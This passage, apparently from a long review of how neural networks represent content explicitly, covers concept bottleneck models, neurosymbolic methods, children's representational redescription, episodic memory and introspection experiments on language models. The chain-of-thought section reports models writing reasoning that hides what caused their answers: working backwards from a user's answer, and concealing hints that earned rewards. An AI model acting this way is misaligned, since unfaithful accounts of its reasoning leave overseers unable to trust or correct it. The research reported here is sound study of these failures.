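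| Ordinary training | Third | 19.9 points | 13.1 points | 3.32 |

These results are less favourable to SCM than the information scores are. In the second layer, the gap between a group's own classes and the others was about 11 points for both SCM and ordinary training, and about 22 points for weight clustering. In the third layer, SCM had the largest gap, at about 18 points.

Clustering's large gap in the second layer came from a very uneven division, in which one group had 69 of the 100 classes and another had three. In the third layer, one group had 86. A group responsible for nearly all classes has a causal role, but the label "most classes" is not very informative. SCM's main advantage is that it produced four groups of similar size, each of which mattered more for its own classes than for others.

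Even so, removing an SCM group from the second layer lowered performance on the other classes by about 11 points. Some images from those classes probably went to that group too, so it handled more than its list of classes suggests. A label such as "dogs" would describe a tendency. If another program treated the group's activity as a reliable sign of a dog, the group would fail the test of a settled reference.

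SCM comes close to making explicit which of a few broad kinds of image the network is processing. The choice of group has its own vehicle, other programs can read it easily, and it affects the answer. But each group contains more than 100 units on average, and those units are unlabeled. If a dog group distinguishes a German shepherd from a Boston terrier, it may do so through a pattern distributed over those units, which a researcher would need a probe or a dictionary to read.

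## Giving modules labels and connecting them to symbolic systems

Rossigneux and Haroun could find out what each group responded to only after training their network. A builder can instead choose the labels first and train parts of a network to match them. Other people and programs then know in advance what each signal is meant to represent. But training can still produce signals that don't match their labels, and this is hard to notice when the network's answers are right.

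### Choosing the concepts first

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named concepts from the input, then computes the answer from those estimates alone. The cat-and-dog classifier could serve as the second stage, because its inputs already stand for pointy ears, a long muzzle and slit pupils. A builder would only need to add an image network that estimates those three values from a photograph.

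Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe a simple way to convert an ordinary network. They resize one layer so that it has one unit per concept, then train the network to minimise

loss = error in the answer + λ × (total error in the concepts)

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. People have to label the training examples with concepts as well as answers, but the trained model needs only the image.

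One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. Another identified 200 species of birds from 112 concepts, such as wing colour. Adding the bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On the x-rays, the root-mean-square error was 0.42 with the bottleneck and 0.44 without it. On the birds, the best bottleneck model chose the wrong species 19.9% of the time, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

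The labels also made the concepts easier to read from the network. The bird models got about 3% of the concepts wrong, while linear probes on an ordinary network got 9% wrong. So if a builder already knows which concepts matter, training a network on them can work better than probing for them afterwards.

### Correcting a concept

Suppose a German shepherd faces the camera, and the image network detects its pointy ears but misses its long muzzle. The classifier then receives 1 for ears and 0 for the other two concepts. Its output is 0.33, which means "cat". If a person changes the muzzle value to 1, the output becomes −0.79, which means "dog", and nothing has to be retrained.

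Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing the model's estimates with the true labels. On the x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Real users would make some mistakes, so the gain might be smaller in practice.

For a correction to work, the answer has to depend on the labelled signals. Koh and colleagues also trained networks that predicted the concepts and the answer side by side, and in these networks changing a concept has no effect on the answer. Corrections have some effect if a builder adds a direct path from the image to the answer, perhaps because the list of concepts is incomplete, but information about the ears can still reach the answer through that path after someone has edited the labelled signal for the ears.

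The training method matters too. Koh and colleagues compared three.

- In *independent* training, the second stage learns from the true concept labels.
- In *sequential* training, the first stage learns the concepts, and the second then learns from its estimates.
- In *joint* training, both stages learn together, so errors in the answer can change how the first stage represents the concepts.

Without corrections, the independent model was slightly less accurate than the others on the x-rays, but it was the most accurate when all ten concepts were corrected, because its second stage had learned from true values. When joint training used a λ of only 0.01, the concepts drifted away from their labels, and replacing them with the true values slightly increased the error.

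### Language models with labelled concepts

In February 2026 the company Guide Labs released Steerling-8B, a language model with a layer of named concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) reports that the model performs about as well as models trained on two to seven times as much data, and that users can trace each word it generates to concepts and to training data. The company's *Steering Interpretable Language Models* shows how to add a concept to steer a general prompt towards a chosen subject, or suppress a concept to keep it out of the text. Guide Labs then trained models over a thousandfold range of computing power, and *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that both capability and interpretability improved with scale.

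Steerling's labels don't cover everything the model represents. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes thousands of concepts the model learned without labels, including British spelling and broken Unicode characters. Guide Labs says the model also has a small correction term for whatever the concepts fail to reconstruct. Changing a labelled concept therefore leaves other information in place.

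In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing Steerling's concepts could correct its mistakes. They gave Steerling short descriptions of patients, some of whom needed urgent care. In the descriptions written by a physician, it detected 47 hazards and missed 85. For each case, the researchers changed the 20 concepts most closely associated with that type of hazard.

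| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Set hazard concepts to high values typical of detected hazards | 19 of 85 | 24 of 47 |
| Suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Changing the hazard concepts worked no better than changing random ones. Basu and colleagues found that nearly all concept values were close to zero and suggest that the concept layer contributed little to the model's answers.

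However, this is a poor test of concept bottlenecks in general. Across all 400 cases, Steerling flagged 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases, so it could barely tell them apart. It is also a base model, which Guide Labs had not trained to follow instructions. The experiment shows that a label does not guarantee useful control, but a fairer test would use a task that the model can already do.

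### Building a network to fit the question

A fixed list of concepts is inconvenient when each question needs different concepts. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in the mid-2010s, assemble a new network for each question. A parser turns the question into a sequence of operations, and a small network carries out each one.

To answer "Is there a dog to the left of the cat?", one module marks where the cat is in the image, and another moves the marked area to the left. A third marks the dogs, a fourth finds where the two areas overlap, and a fifth turns the result into "yes" or "no". The same modules, arranged differently, can answer "Is there a cat to the left of the dog?", so the design makes operations easy to recombine.

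Each module gets its label from its place in the program. Training that checks only the final answer doesn't directly check that the "find the cat" module marks cats. If every cat in the training pictures is lying on a cushion, a module that marks the cushion could work just as well.

The answering part can also be an ordinary symbolic program. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez and Lamb, 2020) describes hybrids in which a network detects objects and a symbolic system answers queries about them. The network has to output its results as symbols, because the symbolic system can't use anything else.

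### Capsules for named objects

Neural-symbolic capsules are modules that each represent a kind of object. In *A Neural-Symbolic Framework for Mental Simulation*, Kissner (2020) designed them by reversing a set of rules for drawing pictures. One rule might draw a house as a square with a triangle on top. Each object has attributes with values from 0 to 1, such as its position or, for an office chair, how corroded it is.

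The house capsule receives the attributes of a square and a triangle and estimates the attributes of a house that could have produced them. It then applies the drawing rule to this estimate and compares the predicted parts with the real ones. If they match, the capsule assigns the house a high confidence. If the triangle is underneath the square, no house in the grammar fits, so the confidence is low. Kissner calls this routing by agreement. When an object can have several arrangements of parts, the capsule uses the one that matches best.

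The result is a tree of named objects, each with its own attributes, like the structure a video game uses to draw a scene. It can represent one animal with pointy ears and another with slit pupils, which the classifier's single list of features can't do.

Routing by agreement checks whether the parts fit together but not whether the name is right, so a birdhouse might pass the same check as a house. Kissner's system can add capsules as it encounters new scenes, but it still needs occasional feedback from a person. Kissner tested it mainly on toy examples.

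### Putting logic into a network

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning. D'Avila Garcez and Lamb compare putting logic into a network to compiling a program, and extracting logic from it to decompiling one. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* describes a cycle in which a builder puts known rules into a network, trains it on examples, runs it, then extracts what it has learned.

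One way to compile logic into a network is to choose the weights by hand. *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) gives a small example with three statements: A is true, C is true if A is true, and C is true if B is true. The network has a unit for each letter and a hidden unit. Each unit adds up its inputs and a constant called a bias, and is on if the total is at least zero.

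| Unit | Input | Bias | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | +1 | Always on |
| B | None | −1 | Always off |
| Hidden | A + B | −1 | On if A or B is on |
| C | Hidden | −1 | On if the hidden unit is on |

Suppose the network starts with B and C on and the other two units off. After one update, A and the hidden unit are on. After another, C is on as well, and the network stays in this state, which gives the result that C is true.

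*Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025) calls this approach strong encoding. It comes with a proof that the initial network represents the rules, but further training can change the weights until the network no longer represents them.

The alternative is soft encoding, which puts the logic into the training loss. Suppose a network gives three statements probabilities of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2, and a rule requires the first two to be true and the third false. If the probabilities are independent, the chance of satisfying the rule is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.192. Training can raise this probability while fitting the data, and can compromise when the rule and the data conflict. A system called Logic Tensor Networks extends the idea to statements about every member of a group, using degrees of truth. A user can then check how well the trained network satisfies a new statement.

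Logic can also be a separate module on top of an ordinary network. *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI* (Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) translates a logical formula into a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer network that assigns a number called energy to each combination of unit values. Combinations that satisfy the formula have the lowest energy. In tests that combined rules with training data, the system learned better than three rivals on five of seven datasets.

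### Extracting rules module by module

D'Avila Garcez and Lamb want to extract rules partly because rules can apply far beyond the training data. A network that has learned to copy numbers may fail on very large ones, whereas the rule f(x) = x works for any number. Extracted rules also let people trace an answer through a series of logical steps.

They argue that extraction is considerably easier one module at a time. Their main example is a stack of restricted Boltzmann machines. An algorithm can extract rules from each machine and give each rule a confidence value. But when researchers combine the rules from the whole stack, accuracy can fall further with each layer. If the rules for each module were right 95% of the time and any error made the final answer wrong, the combined rules for ten modules would be right only about 60% of the time.

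The small classifier shows another way to lose accuracy. Hidden unit A is active whenever an animal has pointy ears or slit pupils, and B whenever it has pointy ears or a long muzzle. Both rules are exactly true. The best way to combine them is to answer "dog" if B is active and "cat" if only A is active.

| Features | A | B | Classifier | Combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ears | 0.6 | 0.3 | Cat | Dog |
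| Muzzle | 0 | 0.8 | Dog | Dog |
| Pupils | 0.5 | 0 | Cat | Cat |
| Ears, muzzle | 0.2 | 1.1 | Dog | Dog |
| Ears, pupils | 1.1 | 0.1 | Cat | Dog |
| Muzzle, pupils | 0.1 | 0.6 | Dog | Dog |
| All three | 0.7 | 0.9 | Dog | Dog |

The combined rules disagree with the classifier in two of the seven cases, including the ordinary cat. They record whether a hidden unit is active but not how active it is, which affects the output. A single rule for the whole network, "dog if the muzzle is long, otherwise cat", matches all seven. But checking it means trying every combination of features, and 30 features would give over a billion combinations.

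D'Avila Garcez and Lamb infer from the loss of accuracy that the knowledge in the stack may have been less modular than researchers had hoped, and they suggest separating the modules more clearly. Judging by the classifier, the form of the signals matters as well. If A and B could only be on or off, rules about whether they are active would lose no information, but the classifier would have less information for the task.

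D'Avila Garcez and Lamb also insist on measuring fidelity, which is how often the extracted rules agree with the network, whether or not the network is right. The rule about long muzzles would misclassify a long-muzzled cat, but the classifier would make the same mistake, so the rule would explain the classifier better than one that got the cat right. Even a faithful set of rules may be as hard to understand as the network if it is huge, though people can still follow the few rules behind one answer.

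### When a network correctly encodes a set of rules

Odense and d'Avila Garcez define what it takes for a network to encode a knowledge base, which is a set of logical statements. An "interpretation" assigns true or false to every basic statement. A model of a knowledge base is an interpretation that makes every statement in the knowledge base true.

The definition needs a map, i, that translates each state of the network into a set of interpretations. For example, unit A being on might mean that statement A is true. It also needs the states that the network eventually settles into or keeps returning to, and a way to combine their interpretations, usually a union or an intersection. In symbols,

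M(N) = Agg({i(x) : x is one of the network's long-run states})

M(N) is the set of interpretations that the network as a whole represents, and Agg is the method of combining them. The network is a *neural model* of a knowledge base L if M(N) is non-empty and every member is a model of L. A neural model of L is also a *semantic encoding* of L if every statement true in all members of M(N) follows from L.

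In ordinary logic, the network for A, B and C is a neural model of its three statements but not a semantic encoding of them. It always settles with A and C on and B off, which satisfies all three statements. But the statements leave open whether B is true, so they don't imply that B is false. In logic programming, anything that the rules can't establish counts as false, so the network encodes the rules exactly.

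The definition depends heavily on the map. D'Avila Garcez and Odense point out that if any map were allowed, someone could choose one that made almost any network encode almost any knowledge base. They compare this to John Searle's argument that, with a suitable interpretation, the wall behind him is running the word processor WordStar. The map therefore needs restrictions, but nobody has found a general set of conditions for choosing it. In a concept bottleneck, the map is the list of labels, and leakage and reasoning shortcuts are two ways it can go wrong.

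### When a concept carries extra information

Leakage occurs when a concept's value carries information that its label doesn't cover. Suppose a jointly trained model has only one concept, pointy ears. It gives the concept a value of 0.1 for animals with floppy ears, 0.6 for cats with pointy ears and 0.9 for dogs with pointy ears. If values above 0.5 count as "pointy", the model always classifies the ears correctly. But the second stage can learn to answer "cat" at 0.6 and "dog" at 0.9, even though both animals have pointy ears.

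Leakage can make corrections harmful. If the model misses a cat's pointy ears and gives them a value of 0.1, a person might correct the value to 1. The second stage would then output "dog", because it has learned to associate high values with dogs.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes the usual design, in which each concept has its own internal value and a formula converts that value into a probability. Training rewards values that predict the concept, but it doesn't prevent them from also carrying other information.

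*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists two remedies. One is to make the concepts binary, so that 0.6 and 0.9 both become 1 and the difference disappears. The other is to train the two stages separately. Independent training works best because the second stage is trained only on true labels and can't learn to use the extra information. Sequential training is less safe because, if the first stage's predictions happen to be less confident for cats' ears than for dogs' ears, the second stage can still learn to use the difference.

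These remedies can reduce accuracy. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, independent training misidentified the species 24.0% of the time, compared with 19.9% for joint training. Leakage may explain part of the gap, but joint training could also have improved the concepts. The average concept error was about 3% for both, but that doesn't settle the question, because a concept can be predicted correctly every time and still leak. A better test is to round the concepts to 0 or 1 and see whether the answers get worse.

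Leakage is also less useful to a model that has all the concepts it needs. If the builder added a concept for long muzzles, encoding that information in the value for ears would help the model less.

### When the answers are right and the concepts are wrong

A reasoning shortcut is a way of satisfying the rules with the wrong concepts. For example, suppose two switches control a hallway lamp, which is on when exactly one of them is up (the XOR rule). A network takes a picture of each switch and estimates two concepts, "first switch up" and "second switch up". A fixed program then applies the rule to these estimates. The only training label is whether the lamp was on.

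Suppose it learns both concepts backwards.

| True positions | Lamp | Network's concepts | Program's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down, down | Off | Up, up | Off |
| Down, up | On | Up, down | On |
| Up, down | On | Down, up | On |
| Up, up | Off | Down, down | Off |

Every answer is right and every concept is wrong. More training on the same kind of data won't help. If the network gives the two concepts probabilities a and b, the probability that the lamp is on is

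a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Replacing a with 1 − a and b with 1 − b leaves this unchanged, so the training loss is the same for the right concepts and the reversed ones.

The mistake appears when someone tries to correct a concept. Suppose the first switch is up and the second is down. The network reads them the wrong way round, as "down, up", but the program still gives the right answer, "on". If a person corrects only the first switch, the program receives "up, up" and wrongly answers "off".

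The shortcut also shows why the encoding map matters. If someone changed the labels to "first switch down" and "second switch down", the same network would be right every time. The network has all the information about the switches but doesn't use it in the way the original labels imply.

### What separate modules and extra labels can fix

Modularity reduces the number of ways to get every answer right with the wrong concepts. For each of the four true combinations of switch positions, two pairs of concepts give the right answer. A single network that takes both pictures as input could use either pair in each case, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 ways to get every answer right. Only one of them has the right concepts throughout. If a separate module processes each switch, only two of the 16 remain, the correct one and the one that reverses both concepts.

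The separate modules then need only one label, because labeling the first switch in one picture rules out the reversed solution. The single network would need a label for each of the four combinations. These counts assume that a network treats all pictures of the same position alike, so a real network would probably need more labels in both cases.

This shortcut doesn't work for some rules. If the lamp were on only when both switches were up, separate modules would have to get both concepts right to answer correctly in all four cases. A single network could still answer correctly while representing the three "off" cases in many wrong ways.

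More varied examples can sometimes replace labels. Suppose a network uses one module to read two handwritten digits, and a program adds them. If the network trains only on 3 + 4 = 7 and 3 + 5 = 8, the module could read 3 as 4, and both 4 and 5 as one less than they are, and every sum would still be right. Adding the example 3 + 3 = 6 rules this out without labelling any digits.

Where labels are necessary, collecting them can take a lot of work. Koh and colleagues found that a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the x-rays performed as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. But each x-ray needed ten concept labels as well as a grade, so the bottleneck used about 2.75 times as many labels in total as the ordinary network. This could still be worthwhile if new x-rays are hard to get, since a doctor who is already grading an image might label its concepts with little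 extra work.

The bird photographs came with about 1.3 million concept labels, which were so noisy that the researchers gave every bird of a species the same values. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a method that doesn't require people to label the images. A language model proposes the concepts, and another model scores how well each one matches an image. The concept scores are only as reliable as the model that produces them, and because they are continuous, they can leak information beyond the concepts themselves.

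### Which tests the design settles

A labelled interface passes two of the five tests for explicit content largely by construction. Each concept has its own vehicle, because the builder assigns it a unit or slot. Anyone with the list of labels can also read the interface easily, although they may miss part of what a leaky value carries.

The design can also give a concept a causal role by sending all information through the labelled signals. Changing a concept can then affect the answer, but not necessarily in the right way, as the x-ray model with a λ of 0.01 and the two-switch network both show. The effect should therefore be checked by correcting concepts one at a time as well as all together, because correcting both switches at once would hide the shortcut.

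Separate units alone are not enough for recombination. A person can set the 112 bird concepts to any combination, but independent training gives the second stage at most 200 combinations, one for each species. Changing a single concept will often produce a combination that was not in the training data. Module networks and logical rules can handle new combinations more systematically, as long as each part does what its label describes.

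A label cannot determine what a signal refers to. Koh and colleagues tested this by training models on images that showed each bird species against one kind of background, then changing the backgrounds. The bottleneck models chose the wrong species about 48% of the time, compared with 63% for an ordinary network. Sharing concepts across species therefore made the models less dependent on the background. But the bottleneck models still got about 7% of the concepts wrong, compared with 3% on the ordinary photographs, so a unit labelled "wing colour" may have responded partly to the background.

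## When a network can use its own content explicitly

A concept bottleneck makes a bird's wing colour easy to read for anyone who has the list of labels, but the network itself may use that value only to help choose a species. On a stricter view, content is explicit only if the system that has it can use it for new purposes. Andy Clark's test of easy and varied use points toward this view, as does Minsky's requirement that one part of a mind be able to exploit what another part has learned. By this standard, a researcher's ability to read the value does not make it explicit for the network.

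### Knowledge in a system and knowledge to a system

Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith made the best-known case for this view in 1993. They argued that people who have mastered a skill then represent its contents again, in a form their other abilities can use. Karmiloff-Smith called this representational redescription. Until it happens, the skill is knowledge in the system but "not yet knowledge to the system", a phrase Dennett (1993) quotes in *Learning and Labeling*.

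Karmiloff-Smith's main example was drawing. In *Constraints on representational change* (1990), she asked 54 children between 4 and 11 to draw a house and then a house that does not exist, and did the same with a man and an animal. Children aged 4 to 6 left parts out or changed their size or shape. Those aged 8 to 10 moved parts around and added parts from other kinds of things, such as wings on a house. She concluded that young children know how to draw a house as a fixed sequence of steps, and that redescription turns this sequence into a set of features they can reorder and combine with features from other drawings.

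McClelland (2021), in *Representational Redescription*, stresses that on Karmiloff-Smith's account children redescribe a skill only after it works, so failure does not drive the change. A simple network, by contrast, stops learning once its answers are right. In the 1980s, McClelland had built a network that reproduced the stages children go through in judging which side of a balance will go down. Karmiloff-Smith responded that it captured the implicit part of the process but not the more important part, the redescription.

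The cat-and-dog classifier has the same limitation. It can't use what it has learned about pointy ears to draw a cat or to list the animals that have them. Someone would have to train another network for those tasks, or read the weights to work out what the classifier has learned.

### Replies to the argument

Later experiments weakened the evidence for a fixed sequence. In *The Development of Cognitive Flexibility*, Spensley and Taylor (1999) found the same age difference when children chose their own changes. But when the experimenters asked for each kind of change explicitly, young children could make all of them, and could also interrupt a drawing partway through. Some of the age difference therefore comes from which changes children think of, rather than which ones their knowledge allows.

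In *Relationships Between Procedural Rigidity and Interrepresentational Change in Children's Drawing Behavior* (2007), Picard and Vinter had 240 children aged 5 to 9 draw combinations such as a house with wings. Older children were better at interrupting their usual routine early, but no better at changing the order of its steps. Picard and Vinter also describe an earlier study in which young children who failed to draw a man with two heads tended to draw two complete men, as if they had to finish the whole routine. So routines seem to constrain young children, though less strictly than Karmiloff-Smith first proposed.

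Abrahamsen (1993), in *Cognizers' Innards and Connectionist Nets*, questions whether the child needs a new representation. A child who can draw a person already has a separate concept of a leg. The child may simply gain a process that uses this concept to find the leg-drawing step and skip it, without the drawing routine itself becoming more explicit. If so, a builder could make a network's content more usable either by rewriting the content or by adding a process that can read it.

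Clark and Karmiloff-Smith suggested that one way to rewrite a network's content is to copy the trained network and remove the copy's least relevant units. The smaller copy might be easier for other processes to handle, while the original kept performing its task. Abrahamsen doubts that this would work for a skill with several steps, because a simple network merges the steps and removing units would not obviously separate them.

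Clark and Karmiloff-Smith thought that people can use language because they can already redescribe what they know. Dennett disagreed, suggesting that redescription may depend on learning a language. A toddler who has heard "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" might start repeating the words near the stove without understanding them. The words then become items that the child can call up elsewhere, compare and eventually understand. This works because words are easy to recognise and are separate from what they label, like a check mark on a box that someone has already searched.

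McClelland describes a more recent attempt to give networks something similar, a system built by Andrew Lampinen in which a pattern of activation sets the weights of a second network. The pattern works as a description of the second network's skill, and another network can transform that pattern. After learning from some games how to turn a winning strategy into a losing one, the system could do the same for other games. But Lampinen arranged this process, whereas Karmiloff-Smith thought children start it themselves.

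### Computation that works for any content

In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2023) locates the difference in how a system processes its representations, and he distinguishes two styles of computation. A step is content-specific if it is reliable only because of what its particular input and output stand for. For example, going directly from "Fido is a dog" to "Fido barks" is reliable because dogs bark, and it doesn't help the system draw conclusions about parrots.

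A non-content-specific step works the same way whatever the representations are about. "All sparrows fly, and Abe is a sparrow, so Abe flies" is still a good inference if we replace sparrows with meerkats and flying with being skittish. Shea thinks human concepts are so useful because the same concept can take part in both content-specific and non-content-specific steps.

A basic network mostly uses content-specific steps. Training teaches it to label one group of pictures "train" and another "cherry", but learning either label helps little with the other. Because the same weights store both, learning a new label can also make the network worse at applying old ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

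Shea counts a representation as explicit if it is a physical item that a computation operates on. Activation patterns in hidden layers qualify, but what the weights store is implicit, because the network can use it only by going from one activation pattern to another. This is close to Steiner's view. Shea's distinction between styles raises the separate question of how generally the system can use its explicit representations.

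Dividing a network into modules doesn't answer that question, because the computation inside a module can be of either style. Finding structured representations doesn't answer it either, because a network could bind "cats" to the role of subject, as GPT-OSS seems to do, and still have learned a separate response for each sentence.

### What an episodic memory adds

Shea's main example comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Some of these systems combine a network with an episodic memory, a growing list of situations the system has met, what it did in each, and the reward that followed. In a new situation, the system estimates the value of an action from its records of that action:

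value = Σ (similarity × reward) / Σ similarity

Here similarity measures how close each recorded situation is to the present one. Suppose a game-playing system has to go left or right, and its memory holds four relevant records.

| Recorded action | Similarity to the present | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 1 |
| Left | 0.3 | 0 |
| Right | 0.5 | 1 |
| Right | 0.5 | 0 |

Left has a value of 0.9/1.2, or 0.75, and right has a value of 0.5, so the system goes left. If it loses, it adds a record with a reward of 0. The next time it reaches exactly the same situation, the new record has a similarity of 1, so the value of going left falls to 0.9/2.2, or about 0.41, and the system goes right. One game changes its choice without changing any weights. A plain network would usually need many small weight changes to make the same change in its choice, and these could disturb its other responses.

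Each record has its own vehicle, so someone could delete the record of the lost game without changing the others. The system can also use its records for more than choosing the next move. In experience replay, it uses them to train its network further. A system that has seen "hat" paired with "dog", and "dog" paired with "key", can learn in this way that "hat" goes with "key", which comes close to using old content for a new purpose.

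The psychologist Charles Gallistel and the computer scientist Adam King gave a more general argument for such memories. Suppose an animal's best route depends on which of ten trees had ripe fruit when it last passed them. There are 1,024 possible combinations. A system that learns only direct responses must be ready for each one, while a system with a memory can store ten facts and look up the ones it needs. Shea does not think the argument is decisive, because some networks without a separate memory can keep track of recent events in their activations. But the argument does explain why adding a separate memory helps, although searching that memory takes longer as it grows.

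Memory alone is not enough for general computation. Some recurrent networks keep a temporary record of earlier inputs but, according to Shea, treat it as one more content-specific input. The episodic systems are flexible because they combine separate records with a procedure that compares any record with any situation. Shea adds that a network can learn such general procedures, so a builder does not always have to supply them.

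Transformers have some of both ingredients. Their token vectors form a record that grows with the text, and attention draws most heavily on the entries that match best. An induction head that continues "Ann" with "Lopez" is fairly general, because it can do the same for other names. Shea nevertheless treats GPT-3's handling of long prompts as mainly content-specific, because its weights have to be set in advance to handle a vast number of possible sequences. The token vectors also record only the current text, so what the model learned in training is still in its weights.

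### Reasoning on paper

Language models can also use written text, which is symbolic in the ordinary sense. Many write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word they write becomes part of the input for the next one. If a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", it can then use "Texas" just as it would use a word from the user's question.

A written word does well on most tests for explicit content. It has its own vehicle, the model and people can both read it, and it can appear in new combinations. It also resembles the labels in Dennett's story, since the model produces it and can then treat it as something it has found. This doesn't require dividing the network into modules, because the text passes information from one run of the whole network to the next.

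A model can write down a step that isn't the reason for its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of 23,423, rounded down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that five times 0.8 is 4. Their attribution graph showed that it had reached 0.8 by working backwards from the user's 4, so the answer determined the step that appeared to support it.

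In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a cause of its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. If a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably made the difference, so a faithful account should mention it. Averaged across hint types, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

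They also trained models in settings where a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to choose that answer almost every time, but in most of the settings they mentioned the hint in fewer than 2% of cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in other work, where models whose prompts biased them towards an answer generally gave plausible reasons for it without mentioning the bias.

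These experiments test whether the text is complete, not whether the model uses it. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without writing anything, so the written steps may have had little effect on the answer. On a long calculation, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing down its intermediate results, so the text is more likely to matter. An experimenter can check by changing one of the written results and seeing whether the answer changes to match. Even if it does, the text may omit something that affected the answer.

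### Asking a model about its own activations

Models can also answer questions about how they work, but a fluent answer may be unrelated to the computation. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1, but its features had produced the sum in a different way.

To test such reports, a researcher needs to know what is in the activations. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic met this need by adding known content to them. Lindsey recorded a model's activations for a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words, which left a vector for bread. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject thoughts into its activations, added a multiple of the vector at one layer, and asked whether the model detected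 an injected thought and what it was about. The answers came from the model itself, unlike a verbalizer's descriptions.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect anything. In successful trials, the model mentioned an injected thought before it named the concept, so it could not have inferred the injection from seeing itself write about bread. Injections also did not make the models say "yes" more often to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no".

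Lindsey also tested whether a model uses such states without being asked to look for them. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and then asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Claude Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. If Lindsey had added the bread vector to the activations before that word, the model more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. Adding the vector after the word had no similar effect. This is good evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to judge its output as well as to produce it, though the invented reasons show that it can reliably report little else.

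### Noticing without naming

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the main experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts and excluded incoherent answers.

| Model | Noticed an injection, at the best layer | Named the concept, at the best layer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

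Both models detected injections much more often than they correctly named the injected concept. The most common wrong answer was "apple" for both, at 74.8% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21.3% of Llama's. If the models had partial access to the content, their mistakes should have tended to resemble the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then guess what it is. Some correct answers may occur simply because adding a vector for bread makes a model more likely to output "bread".

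The absence of false alarms is limited evidence, since 0 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%. A bigger worry is that an injection might make a model say "yes" to strange questions. At one of the settings that worked well for detection, Qwen said "yes" 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often to the real question than to either of these, so a general tendency to say "yes" explains only part of the result. In a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that a general shift towards "yes" explained the whole effect.

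*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how Gemma-3-27B detects an injection. Some features soon after the injected layer respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". Naming the concept relies on largely separate parts in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results.

This ability came from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported a thought in about 40% of trials with an injection and 42.3% of trials without one, so its reports didn't indicate whether a thought had been injected. Training also made it less likely to report thoughts it could detect. When the researchers removed a direction in its activations that makes it refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0 to 7.3%. The model's usual answers therefore understate how often it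 has the information needed to answer "yes".

### What the model detects

It is still unclear whether a model that notices an injection represents its own state. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) contrasts this with a simpler possibility, that the model is sensitive to irregularities and reports them. Similarly, a reader can stumble over an odd word without thinking about their own thinking. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) cites evidence that models can't reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input, which supports the simpler account.

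*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) gives some evidence on the other side. Its experiments changed the model's hidden states at one position without changing the visible text, and the model then had to identify that position. The study found that the model processes the internal signal and regulates whether to report it before answering, so the disturbance does not translate directly into a position label. However, the paper notes that the first stage may be detecting an anomaly. The experiments are strong evidence that some reports depend on the activations they describe, but they do not settle whether the model represents those activations as its own.

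Researchers have also tested whether a model knows more about itself than an outsider could learn from its behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports mixed results. One model trained to predict its own behaviour did so better than a second model trained on the first one's behaviour. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgments matched the probabilities they themselves assign to sentences no better than they matched the probabilities other models assign.

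### Teaching a model to report

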